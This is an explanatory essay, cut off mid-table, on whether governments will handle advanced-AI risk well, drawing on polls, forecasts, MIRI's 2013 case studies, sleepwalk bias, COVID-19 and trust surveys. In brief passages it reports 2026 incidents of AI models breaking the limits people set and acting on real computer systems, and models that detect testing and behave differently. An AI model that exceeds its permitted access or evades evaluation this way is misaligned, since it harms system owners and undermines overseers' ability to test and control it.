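# Will governments handle AI risk reasonably? What publics, officials and experts expect

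## The question and the kinds of evidence that bear on it

Writers on AI safety were already debating in 2013 whether governments would handle the risks of advanced artificial intelligence reasonably, and the question is still open. Handling them reasonably means noticing if advanced AI becomes dangerous, acting in time and acting well. Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed skilled people across many tasks, including systems that nobody has built yet. AI risk is the chance that such systems cause large-scale harm through misuse, accident or loss of control. Nobody can check in advance how governments will respond, so people argue from indirect evidence: how governments dealt with earlier dangers, what voters and experts tell pollsters, what forecasters predict, and what governments have done about AI so far.

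The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviews the harms that people fear from AI. Governments began the series after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control, is more speculative. Some experts think it could end in human extinction. Others find that implausible, either because they doubt that AI systems will ever have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour first.

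Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) recounts several incidents that came to light in July and August 2026, in which AI models broke through the limits that people had set for them and acted against real computer systems. These incidents do not amount to loss of control in the sense above, which also requires that people cannot readily regain control. But it is harder to assume that AI systems lack the necessary abilities than it was a year ago, and according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems.

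The answer matters to people outside government who are deciding how much to do about AI risk. A foundation considering whether to fund safety research, or a graduate choosing a career, can sensibly do less about a danger that officials will deal with anyway, just as private citizens can leave air traffic control to the government. If officials probably won't deal with it, outside work is worth more, and it helps to know which part of the job they are likely to handle badly.

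*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a May and June 2026 survey by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks people to put probabilities on future events. The survey asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 10% chance of one by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and a 2% chance if progress is slow. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before deaths reached that scale. An estimate like 10% therefore already includes a guess about how governments will respond, and multiplying it by a separate probability that governments fail counts the risk of government failure twice.

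### What handling the risk reasonably involves

"Reasonably" is too vague to measure, but it is easier to measure when split into four abilities: noticing a danger, acting before it causes harm, choosing measures that fit the risk, and enforcing them. A government can be good at one of these and very bad at another.

To notice a serious AI danger before the worst harm occurs, governments depend on warning signs, meaning observable events or test results that suggest the danger is near. They see many of these signs second-hand. The United Nations panel found that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that developers largely design the safety tests of their own products. AI models also increasingly detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently, which makes the results less reliable. Most governments in advanced economies lack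 the technical staff to follow the field, so a warning sign could stay in a company's files, or even reach a ministry, without any official understanding what it meant.

A government can see a sign of coming harm and still fail to act in time. Officials who act early risk locking in rules that do not work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". The dilemma is worse because the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed American national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They report that even if a sign of impending loss of control appeared, respondents saw no institutional mechanism for acting on it. The respondents mostly know the US government from the inside, so their judgement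 is weak evidence about other countries.

A rule also has to suit the risk it is meant to reduce. Some current rules impose duties on developers according to how much computing power they used to train a model. That was a fair proxy for a model's ability while bigger training runs were the main way to get better models. Developers can now also improve results by giving a model more computing power each time someone uses it, so a training threshold may miss a dangerous system. Rules can also restrict too much. Keeping AI out of power grids and hospitals lowers one risk but gives up any good the systems would have done there.

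Enforcement depends on state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, including its expertise, staff, legal powers and speed. Some features of AI make enforcement hard even for a capable state. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies. Firms can move to a country with looser rules, and a system built in one country can cause harm in another.

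A government needs all four abilities, so its chance of success is lower than its chance of managing any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that it has an 80% chance of managing each one once it has managed the ones before. Its chance of managing all four is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. This estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because governments often get more than one try, and a clumsy response to a small accident can prepare them for a larger one. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about whether governments will get such chances to learn with AI.

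People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about what is reasonable. Two legislators might both think a proposed licensing scheme would cut a 2% risk of disaster to 1% but delay useful medical systems by two years. One fears inaction and calls the scheme overdue. The other fears overreach and calls it reckless, perhaps because the delay would also lead to deaths or because the licensing office might abuse its new powers.

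Real officials are split as well. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system's behavior matches what people intend. Most practitioners in the think tank's survey leaned toward putting safety ahead of speed. They largely agreed that very capable AI would come soon, with 63% expecting human-level general systems by 2032, but they differed widely over how much risk of catastrophe was acceptable. So someone who calls a government's conduct unreasonable may think it has misread the danger, or may disagree with how it weighs that danger against the risks of moving slowly.

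### Wanting rules, trusting governments and predicting what they do

Surveys about government and AI contain three kinds of question, and commentators often treat an answer to one as an answer to another.

In a demand question, a pollster asks what government should do. An invented example is "Does the government regulate AI too much, too little, or about the right amount?" A confidence question is about trust, such as "How much do you trust the government to regulate AI well?" A forecasting question is about the probability or date of a defined event, so someone can later check the answer against what happened. An example is "What is the probability that, by 31 December 2029, a US federal law will require companies to obtain a licence before training their largest AI models?"

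A hypothetical nurse in Ohio wants strict rules on AI after watching a chatbot give a patient dangerous advice about medication. She does not trust Congress to write them, because she expects the companies' lobbyists to control the wording. She also puts the chance of a licensing law by the end of 2029 at 75%, since she thinks one bad accident would make both parties eager to be seen acting. Her three answers are consistent. A newspaper would be wrong to cite her support for strict rules as evidence of public faith in regulation, or her distrust of Congress as a sign that no law is coming.

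Demand questions rarely mention trade-offs, so respondents can ask for more regulation without giving anything up for it. Confidence questions don't define "well" or "effectively", so people who distrust the government because they expect weak rules may be counted together with people who expect stifling ones.

Forecasting questions avoid that vagueness by using a resolution criterion, the written rule that decides whether a forecast event has happened, but this also makes them narrow. LEAP's forecasters estimated when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June 2026, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was a forceful step, but as *Forecasting Major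 Risks from AI* explains, it did not count because the models had already been released. A reader who saw only "not yet resolved" could think that no government had stepped in.

Forecasting questions suit some parts of reasonable handling better than others. It is easy to settle whether a legislature passes a law by a given date, but people may still be arguing decades later about whether the law fits the risk. A forecaster can therefore be confident that governments will act and still seriously doubt that they will act well.

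### Whose answers, and how far they reach

Several groups answer these questions, each with different knowledge and blind spots. Members of the public can judge their governments from experience as voters, but few follow AI closely. AI researchers know the technology but may have no special insight into legislatures. Officials and legislators know how decisions get made, but many have built careers in the institutions they are judging. They are part of the elites, people whose position gives them unusual influence over policy, including military officers, company leaders and leading researchers. Forecasters include superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on world events. That record covers only events that have already resolved, so it is weaker evidence of skill at judging unprecedented events decades away.

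Poll results depend on which group is asked. LEAP asked its participants how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% for the public.

How the pollster found them matters just as much. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known, nonzero chance of being included, as when a computer draws addresses at random from a national list. This lets a pollster draw conclusions about a whole country from a thousand people. The margin of error is the likely distance between the sample's answer and the answer the pollster would have got by asking everybody. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from an association of opinion pollsters, gives an example in which 58% of a sample approve of a governor and the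 margin is 3 percentage points. The true figure then probably lies between 55% and 61%, where "probably" conventionally means 95 times in 100.

For a simple random sample of n people who split about evenly, the margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(0.25/n). A sample of 1,000 gives a margin of about 3 points, and doubling the sample to 2,000 reduces that by less than one point. If 200 of the 1,000 are under thirty, the margin for that group is about 7 points. Small gaps between age groups or parties may therefore be due to chance. The formula covers only random sampling error, and a larger sample doesn't correct the bias from a badly worded question.

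Studies of experts and officials often invite a sample rather than drawing one at random. The organisers decide whom to approach, and those who accept may care more about the subject than those who don't reply. Many online polls of the public have a related weakness because they recruit volunteers. A brief from OPRE (2024), a US government research office, attributes the appeal of such methods to lower costs and falling response rates. AAPOR states that the ordinary margin of error does not apply to these samples. Some pollsters publish a plus-or-minus figure anyway, but it rests on modelling assumptions that may be hard to check.

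The think tank's survey of national security practitioners had 111 respondents, 87% of whom had served or were serving in the US government. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 points, but no such margin can be calculated here because the organisers sought out people with particular experience, and no complete list of such people exists to sample from. The results are good evidence that well-placed people hold certain views, but much weaker evidence of how common those views are in Washington.

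In international polls, the median across countries is the middle figure when the national percentages are put in order, so with 25 countries it is the thirteenth. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a 25-country median of 55%. India and Greece each count once in that median, although India has more than a hundred times as many people. The 55% is therefore the figure for the middle country, not the share of all people living in the 25 countries.

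The median expert answer is likewise only the middle answer in a group, and few members may share it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and the researchers describe the responses as clustering at the extremes.

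## Arguments from how governments handled earlier dangers

In 2013 there was little polling or forecasting about governments and advanced AI, so people trying to predict what officials would do mostly looked at how they had behaved in the past. That year Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, asked whether the world's elites would navigate its creation "just fine" without special efforts by people worried about the danger. His answer in *Elites and AI* was "probably not", but he also set out an argument that they would. Much of what people have said since supports or attacks one of the steps in that argument.

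### The argument for hope

The argument's premises are that visible signals will precede advanced AI, that elites who see the signals will take safety measures, and that those measures will be enough. Muehlhauser presented this case only for the sake of argument. He credited its structure to Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run effects of AI, but noted that Shulman might not endorse the details.

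Signals of advancing AI seemed likely because AI had mostly improved gradually. Performance in vision, speech, games and robotics rose fairly smoothly, and new ideas often needed years of tweaking before they worked well. Tests comparing machines with people would show the gap closing, and researchers could track how good AI systems were at improving themselves.

The evidence that elites would then act was that governments had dealt effectively with the risk of asteroid strikes and were spending large sums on climate change. Self-interest should also motivate officials more on AI than on climate change, since an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them and their families.

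Governments' measures might be enough for several reasons. Leaders who can't follow the technical arguments can still find good advisers by crude methods, such as looking for Nobel prizes. The easiest AI systems to build might also have an easily adjusted tendency to act. Early systems could help solve the safety problems of later ones, and rival countries might avoid an arms race.

Muehlhauser doubted every step. He put the chance of no visible signals above 10%. He thought elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, and he listed the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War among those they had handled badly. He also expected their safety measures to fall short.

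Someone can find most of the premises likely and still doubt the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90% chance of visible signals, a 70% chance that elites who see them take safety measures, and a 50% chance that those measures suffice. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 32%. Being certain about the signals would raise that only to 35%, while raising the chance that the measures suffice to 90% would raise it to 57%.

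The chance that everything turns out fine is higher than 32%, because advanced AI may turn out to be easy to control, in which case it hardly matters whether governments noticed anything. If that were true in a fifth of the remaining cases, the total would be about 45%.

Optimists and pessimists disagree most about whether the measures will suffice, and a lot of that disagreement is about engineering. Bensinger (2023), in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, explains that very high estimates of doom depend on strong claims about how hard making AI safe is, and only on weak claims about society. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here usually means AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks.) Someone who thinks AI safety is about as hard as aircraft safety can expect ordinary regulators to cope, but evidence that governments are normally competent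 won't much reassure a person who thinks one early mistake would be fatal, because governments would then need to do better than they ever have.

People still disagree somewhat about signals, but the dispute has changed since 2013. AI has improved in public view, and the incidents of July and August 2026 were hard to miss. Pessimists now worry more that people will draw the wrong conclusion from a "warning shot", an event in which AI does real damage short of a catastrophe. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a clear AI disaster will almost certainly come from a fairly weak system, because a superintelligent one wouldn't make clumsy mistakes that people could recover from. Officials might then respond sensibly to the accident without drawing any conclusions about the systems that could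 kill everyone.

### Can leaders act on a danger they see?

Muehlhauser and two interns also collected quotes about elites and AI. He warned that these were only the quotes they happened to find, so they didn't represent any particular group and weren't strong evidence about what was true. One reader called the sample "very locally biased", which is fair, since several of the people quoted worked for MIRI or moved in the same circles. Counting the optimists and pessimists would therefore be pointless, but some of their reasons are still relevant.

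Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, expected people to face easier control problems before harder ones, with the stakes rising slightly each time. He also expected companies to have commercial reasons to solve these problems, because a system nobody can control is a poor product. The cryptographer Wei Dai thought elites might scramble to slow AI down at the last minute, probably too late.

The economist James Miller worried that leaders could fully understand the danger and still not stop. In his example, the United States and China can each develop superhuman AI slowly and fairly safely, or quickly and dangerously. Each would like both to go slowly. But if China goes slowly, the United States can win by going fast, and if China goes fast, the United States doesn't want to be left behind. China reasons the same way, so both go fast. Anna Salamon, then at MIRI, was more hopeful, because nobody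 benefits if AI gets out of control and kills everyone. Robin Hanson, another economist, called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely, but didn't explain why.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes Miller's worry further with a mathematical model in which even a warning shot fails to slow the race. In a simplified version, let V be the value of winning, D the damage from a disaster, and p the chance that the winner causes one. The winner expects V − pD. The loser gains nothing but faces the same risk, so it expects −pD. Winning is therefore better than losing by V, however large D is. A frightening accident may convince both countries that D is enormous without giving either a reason to let the other win.

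The incentive to race is stronger if each country trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster if it wins and a 20% chance if China wins. Its advantage from winning is V + 0.1D, where D is the harm from a disaster and V is the value of winning apart from that risk. An accident that raises its estimate of D therefore gives it more reason to hurry.

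The result depends on assuming that somebody will win the race whatever happens. An agreement that both sides can check would remove that assumption, and rules that make the winner pay for damage or share its gains would change the payoffs. In the model, a warning shot works if it is severe enough to bring in such rules. Countries have occasionally held back without any agreement. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, pointed to the US decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. He attributed the decision to the realization that such weapons would be hard to create but easy to copy, and could end up with terrorists.

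### Which past dangers resemble advanced AI?

Historical cases are easy to cherry-pick, so MIRI tried to decide what makes a case comparable. It asked Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, to study how policy-makers had handled past dangers, and committed in advance to publishing all the correspondence. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) summarizes the results after only a few cases. Sinick and Muehlhauser chose six features they expected the arrival of advanced AI to have. The table compares two of the cases.

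| Expected feature of advanced AI | 2008 financial crisis | Smallpox eradication |
|---|---|---|
| It may become a major threat at a hard-to-predict time | Partly. Crises come as a surprise, but they recur with some regularity | No. The disease was around for millennia before the campaign |
| The world may have very little experience with it | Mostly not. The crisis was new in degree rather than in kind | Partly. Nobody had eradicated a disease, but some countries had eliminated smallpox at home |
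| A good outcome may need difficult global coordination | Fairly close. Coordination was hard, but mostly within one country | Yes, though in otherwise different circumstances |
| Preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance | Unknown. Sinick didn't go deep enough to tell | Partly. Countries had done most of the work before the campaign |
| Policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve it | Partly. Their reputations were at risk, but not their lives | Countries had a financial incentive. The US spent about $100 million on routine vaccination in 1968 |
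| Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit humanity | Partly. The damage was far smaller, but closer in scale than in the other cases | Yes. The disease killed about 2 million people a year in the mid-1960s |

The financial crisis was the closest match to AI risk among the cases Sinick examined in any detail, though not a very close one. He still thought it posed "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will deal successfully with AI risk. The crisis hurt most businesses and workers, including many powerful people, yet those people didn't foresee it and coordinate to prevent it.

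Sinick also thought the reasons for the failure could carry over to AI. When Brooksley Born, a US regulator, warned about excessive borrowing, senior officials including Larry Summers dismissed her warnings. They were overconfident and gave too little weight to unlikely disasters. Some risks also fell outside every agency's responsibilities, so each agency could assume another was responsible. This analysis relies mainly on one book, *After the Music Stopped* by Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, and MIRI acknowledged that a firm conclusion would need many more sources.

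MIRI considered climate change a poor comparison because its worst effects will fall on poor people in poor countries, so leaders have less personal reason to prevent it than they would a danger to their own lives. MIRI also thought the expected damage was far smaller than from AI. Geomagnetic storms, bursts of solar activity that can damage satellites and power grids, were a poor comparison simply because the expected damage was too small. Even the highest estimate Sinick found, $30 billion a year, comes to $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while the financial crisis cost Americans about $13 trillion. The eradication of smallpox was a great success of global cooperation, but the disease was old and familiar.

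Sinick barely started on two cases that might have mattered more. One was the ozone layer, for which he summarized the first hundred pages of one book about the discovery that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying it. MIRI thought policy-makers might have solved this global problem surprisingly fast, though people dispute whether they acted promptly enough. MIRI left the case for further study.

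The other was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. Sinick found many poor decisions before and during the crisis. He argued that running even an only about 1% risk of all-out war counts against elites, who had strong personal reasons to avoid it. MIRI cautioned that this was only a guess based on a shallow investigation.

Sinick judged the missile crisis by the risk that leaders took rather than by how it ended. But in Muehlhauser's collection of opinions, he judged nuclear history by its results, and he appears as an optimist partly because countries have built more than 10,000 nuclear weapons and used only two. Both judgements are reasonable, but they tend toward opposite conclusions, and the six features give no way to choose between the two standards.

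The features also depend on assumptions about AI. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually would not put much weight on the world's lack of experience, since governments would gain experience along the way. Policy-makers have a strong personal incentive only if they believe the danger is real. Sinick noticed that a person who thinks the risk is small can agree that somebody ought to deal with it but leave it to others. An official who thinks that way about AI behaves much like an official dealing with climate change, the case MIRI set aside.

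### Do pessimists forget that people react?

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) argued that people who predict disasters tend to forget that others will try to prevent them, a tendency he called sleepwalk bias. Karl Marx, for example, didn't expect the ruling classes to do enough to head off revolution. Before 2000, many people feared that computers would fail because they stored years as two digits, and programmers then fixed many of the computers.

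Schubert gave two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how millions of people will respond to it. The second is that forecasters often mix predictions, meaning what they would bet on, with warnings about what will happen if nobody acts. If people mistake a warning for a prediction, it looks far too gloomy once somebody has acted on it.

The gloomy version may also be more useful. People expect somebody to act, so they easily dismiss "there will be a disaster if nobody acts", whereas "there will probably be a disaster" gets attention and may prompt people to prevent it. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* instead recommends conditional predictions, such as one probability of catastrophe if governments require safety tests and another if they don't. Neither probability has to change merely because the forecast persuaded someone to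 pass a law.

Readers answered Schubert with disasters that people did walk into: the First World War, which followed a month of diplomacy, the shortage of lifeboats on the *Titanic*, and the 2008 crisis. Schubert had not denied that such things happen, only that they happen as often as people expect. He later listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- the catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react;
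- it is hard to observe, or it is unclear whether it will happen at all;
- more immediate concerns crowd it out, especially among voters;
- conflict or free-riding gets in the way;
- the problem is technically harder than people first thought.

AI could meet all of these conditions, and Schubert named it as a possible example of a danger that is hard to observe. So one can accept that sleepwalk bias is common and still think AI is an exception. Schubert suspected that forecasters don't distinguish enough between dangers that people are likely to sleepwalk into and other dangers.

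His list leaves out companies that profit from delay. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe how demands for stronger evidence helped delay regulation of tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. People in those cases were arguing about the danger more than overlooking it, and the industry helped prolong the argument. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also discusses tobacco and oil companies, which misrepresented important data, but cautions that AI companies may not share their motives.

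In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) applied Schubert's point to AI safety writers' stories about the future. In one, someone uses AI to create a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert had objected that a deadly accident involving a new, poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would frighten people much more than an oil spill, which is familiar to them.

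Barnett thought events had proved Schubert right. By late 2023, President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held an international summit, and leading scientists had signed a statement about extinction, even though AI had barely affected the economy. Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible rules for detecting deception by the most powerful models.

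President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, so government attention to AI one year doesn't guarantee that rules will be in place the next. Still, concern has grown without a catastrophe. *Warning shots* (2026) says it has risen very fast since the start of 2026, and suggests that job losses could also create the political will to stop AI.

Barnett worried more that governments would hurry into bad rules. In 1998 Congress banned people from breaking the digital locks on films and music, even when the copying itself was legal. Some critics think the law has discouraged research on cryptography and made computers less secure. Nuclear power may be another example. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 did too little harm to measure, according to AI Impacts, a research group that keeps a list of past warning signs. Construction of new US nuclear plants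 then stopped for decades. But regulation had been tightening before the accident, and utilities had already cancelled many planned plants, so it's hard to tell how much the accident contributed to the halt.

If Barnett is right, governments will see the signals and respond to them, but they may respond poorly. The weak step in the argument for hope is therefore the last one, that governments will respond well.

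### COVID-19 as a practice run

The coronavirus pandemic tested how governments respond to a danger that experts had warned about for years. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020) uses it to examine the common hope that society will cope if AI develops slowly. "Slow" here follows Christiano's definition, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3% annual growth, a doubling takes about 23 years, so even the slow scenario would feel abrupt.

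Slow AI development should give governments time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna argued that institutions had the same chances with COVID-19 and that most wasted them. Countries had learned from the SARS epidemic, but some of the lessons didn't apply because people without symptoms could spread the new virus. Western governments had at least a month's notice while it spread in China, but most failed to stock up on protective equipment or prepare enough tests. As late as March 2020, people were still calling it "just like the flu", and anyone who acted early risked looking hysterical.

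In a later review, Krakovna added more examples. Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because politicians didn't want to cancel Christmas. Canada and Britain restricted travel to keep out the Omicron variant when it was already spreading at home. But governments generally moved faster against Omicron than against the original virus, and this gave Krakovna some hope because small AI disasters might likewise teach institutions to respond better, at least to similar disasters.

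Commenters doubted that a pandemic was a good comparison. One pointed out that most institutions took about two months to act, which was too slow for a virus but might be fast enough for AI if the warnings come years ahead. Engineers can also study faults in weak AI systems and fix them before they build stronger ones, while nobody can prevent every new virus. Another thought the pandemic was more like a sudden AI breakthrough, since the virus had been irrelevant to almost everyone a few months earlier.

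Krakovna replied that the better comparison was with the years before 2020, when governments had already seen several epidemics and still didn't prepare. That is a good answer on preparation, but it does little to explain away the speed of the later response, when governments that had done very little closed schools and borders within weeks. The pandemic suggests that governments are much better at reacting to harm that voters can see than at preventing harm that experts predict. That ability to react would help with AI only if the first visible harm left time to use it.

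In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) recalls urging people to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI, and in particular to seek a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He thought this should be much easier than restraining AI, because millions of people had just died in a pandemic and only a few researchers had much to lose, whereas enormous commercial forces favor rushing ahead with AI. Campaigners nevertheless achieved "approximately nothing". Soares concluded that if governments can't ban this research even after such a warning, nobody should count on a warning shot to make them restrain AI.

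Soares's critics pointed to government successes: the handling of the year 2000 computer bug, the tracking of asteroids, the American response to the attacks of September 2001, and the Nunn-Lugar program, which helped secure weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. Governments are also so large and varied that they can do one task well and fail at an easier one. A British commenter concluded from the pandemic that policy was fairly easy to influence. A defender of Soares replied that AI was harder than anything on the critics' list, so governments would have to do better than they ever had. By then the two sides were arguing about how hard AI safety is, which evidence from pandemic policy can't settle.

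Soares may also have judged too early. One reply to him noted that campaigners often need six to ten years to get a major law passed. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a new policy. The government did act, though five years after the pandemic began and with an order that fell far short of a worldwide ban. A delay that long would be too slow for a danger that changes as fast as AI, even if it would be tolerable for one that grows slowly.

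In the interview *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, Shulman later suggested that governments might do better next time with an AI adviser. He imagined one that could have shown officials exactly which rules and appointments were delaying a vaccine. This is a newer version of the old hope that early AI would help with the problems of later AI. Such an adviser would help most where officials want to act and don't know how, but Krakovna's examples are mostly of governments that had the advice and didn't follow it.

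### A few cases, chosen by the people arguing

Arguments from history would be weak evidence even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose someone found five past dangers comparable to AI, and governments had handled two of them well. Someone who began by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely could conclude only that the rate has a 95% chance of lying between 12% and 78%. That calculation also assumes that the five cases are a random sample, which they never are.

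*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI warning shots* acknowledges that it has a single case and that its probabilities rest more on prior beliefs than on the accident. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history and found similar cautions: there was only one early nuclear age, its records may be biased, and nobody can rerun it with different decisions.

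Hatz still found the comparison useful, because most of these works weren't trying to predict how well governments would do. Some used nuclear history to learn what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently seeing it as a way to lock in American dominance, and several scholars conclude that AI agreements should not make one country's lead permanent. Others find it more striking that governments took such a radical idea seriously. These lessons could help someone draft a treaty, but they don't show how likely countries are to sign it.

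Who picks the cases matters just as much. Climate change appears in the argument for hope because governments spend heavily on it, and in Muehlhauser's list of failures because the spending hasn't solved it. The Option Space, a newsletter that is more open than most about its choices, studied when warning shots have led to international agreements. It picked well-documented events that often come up in discussions of AI and that led to differing amounts of cooperation. Comparing successes with failures is a sensible way to find out what helps, and the newsletter identifies five conditions that seem to need to be in place before a crisis. But a sample chosen to include both can't show how often governments succeed.

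Memory distorts the sample further. If governments faced twenty serious dangers, prevented twelve and bungled eight, people might remember all eight disasters but only three of the quiet successes. The success rate would then look like 3 in 11, or 27%, instead of 60%. This illustrates Schubert's complaint and suggests that pessimists should discount their examples.

Other distortions favor the optimists. Officials get credit for averting some disasters that were never going to happen. Near misses can also look like proof of safety. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes how people ignore early faults because nothing terrible follows, until a serious accident leads to an investigation that finds many warnings. The historical record also can't include a case in which governments let humanity die out, however likely that once was, because nobody would be left to record it.

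A reader of Schubert's post suggested that a better test would be to collect a representative sample of predictions and warnings and see how they turned out. A researcher could, for example, list every serious danger that major scientific bodies warned about between 1970 and 1990, regardless of what happened next. Other people could then judge how real each danger was and how well governments dealt with it. This would be slow, and people would dispute many of the judgements, but whoever was making the argument would no longer choose the cases. The 2025 research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* still listed a much more modest project, historical case studies of warning shots and what followed them, among the questions that needed work.

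## How much publics trust governments to regulate AI

In a typical country, slightly more than half of adults say they trust their own country or government to regulate AI. The share is well below that in the United States. Beyond those two findings, the figures depend heavily on who asked and how, and the wording of the question seems to matter a great deal. For example, two respected organizations polled Argentines in early 2025. One found that 61% trusted Argentina's government to regulate AI, while the other found that 33% trusted Argentina to do so.

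### Two polls in 34 countries

Between 21 March and 4 April 2025, the polling company Ipsos (2025) asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries how far they agreed with the statement "I trust the government of ... to regulate AI responsibly", with their own country filled in. On average, 54% agreed and 37% disagreed. Agreement was highest in Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%) and Malaysia (73%), and lowest in the United States (31%), Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%). Ipsos added the question that year, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. Stanford University's yearly collection of AI statistics, the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), still uses the 2025 results.

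The 54% is an average of the 30 national figures, not weighted by population. Nearly all the interviews took place online. Ipsos considers its samples representative of adults under 75 in 17 of the countries, but in the other 13 they overrepresent people who live in cities or have more education or money. The eight most trusting countries are all among those 13, so some of their apparent trust may be due to who answers online polls there. This doesn't seem to have mattered much in Indonesia, where another poll, conducted face to face, found 74% trust.

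*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the other poll, which the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American organization, ran in 25 countries. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025, by phone in 13 countries, face to face in ten, and through an online panel in Australia. It also surveyed 3,605 Americans between 24 and 30 March, using a panel it recruits by drawing home addresses at random. These national samples are better than Ipsos's, especially in poorer countries where many people are rarely online.

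Pew asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, and several other countries and organizations, "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". They could answer a lot, some, not too much, none at all, or not sure. A median of 55% had a lot of or some trust in their own country, and 32% had little or none. Trust was highest in India, at 89%, and lowest in Greece, at 22%.

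When Pew asked Indian adults how much they had heard about AI, 35% said they had heard nothing at all and another 19% gave no answer. Yet 89% expressed trust in India to regulate it, so at least 43% trusted their country to regulate something they had not said they had heard of. They were probably expressing how they felt about India. Many people elsewhere may have done the same with their own countries, but this is harder to detect where more people have heard of AI.

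Pew also asked about trust in foreign governments and the European Union, which may matter more for AI risk than trust in one's own government. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so a German's safety depends partly on what the US and Chinese governments do. The median share with at least some trust was 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. In Germany, 70% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, but only 33% trusted the United States and 23% trusted China. Americans trusted the European Union (43%) about as much as their own country (44%). More Greeks trusted China (34%) than trusted Greece.

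Neither poll reports how people in China rate their own government, which leaves a large gap in the picture.

### Why the polls disagree about the same countries

The two headline figures, 54% and 55%, are close mostly by luck, so neither is good confirmation of the other. In the 21 countries that both polls covered, the average was 56% for Pew and 49% for Ipsos, and the gap in many individual countries was much larger. Pew's figure was higher in 14 countries, Ipsos's was higher in six, and the two were the same in Spain.

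The table shows ten of the 21. Pew's results are in the two columns about trust in the country, and Ipsos's are in the column about the government. The gap is Pew's total minus Ipsos's.

| Country | A lot of trust in the country | A lot or some trust in the country | Agree that they trust the government | Gap in points | How Pew interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 18% | 64% | 40% | +24 | Phone |
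| India | 71% | 89% | 65% | +24 | Face to face |
| Germany | 22% | 70% | 49% | +21 | Phone |
| Netherlands | 20% | 68% | 48% | +20 | Phone |
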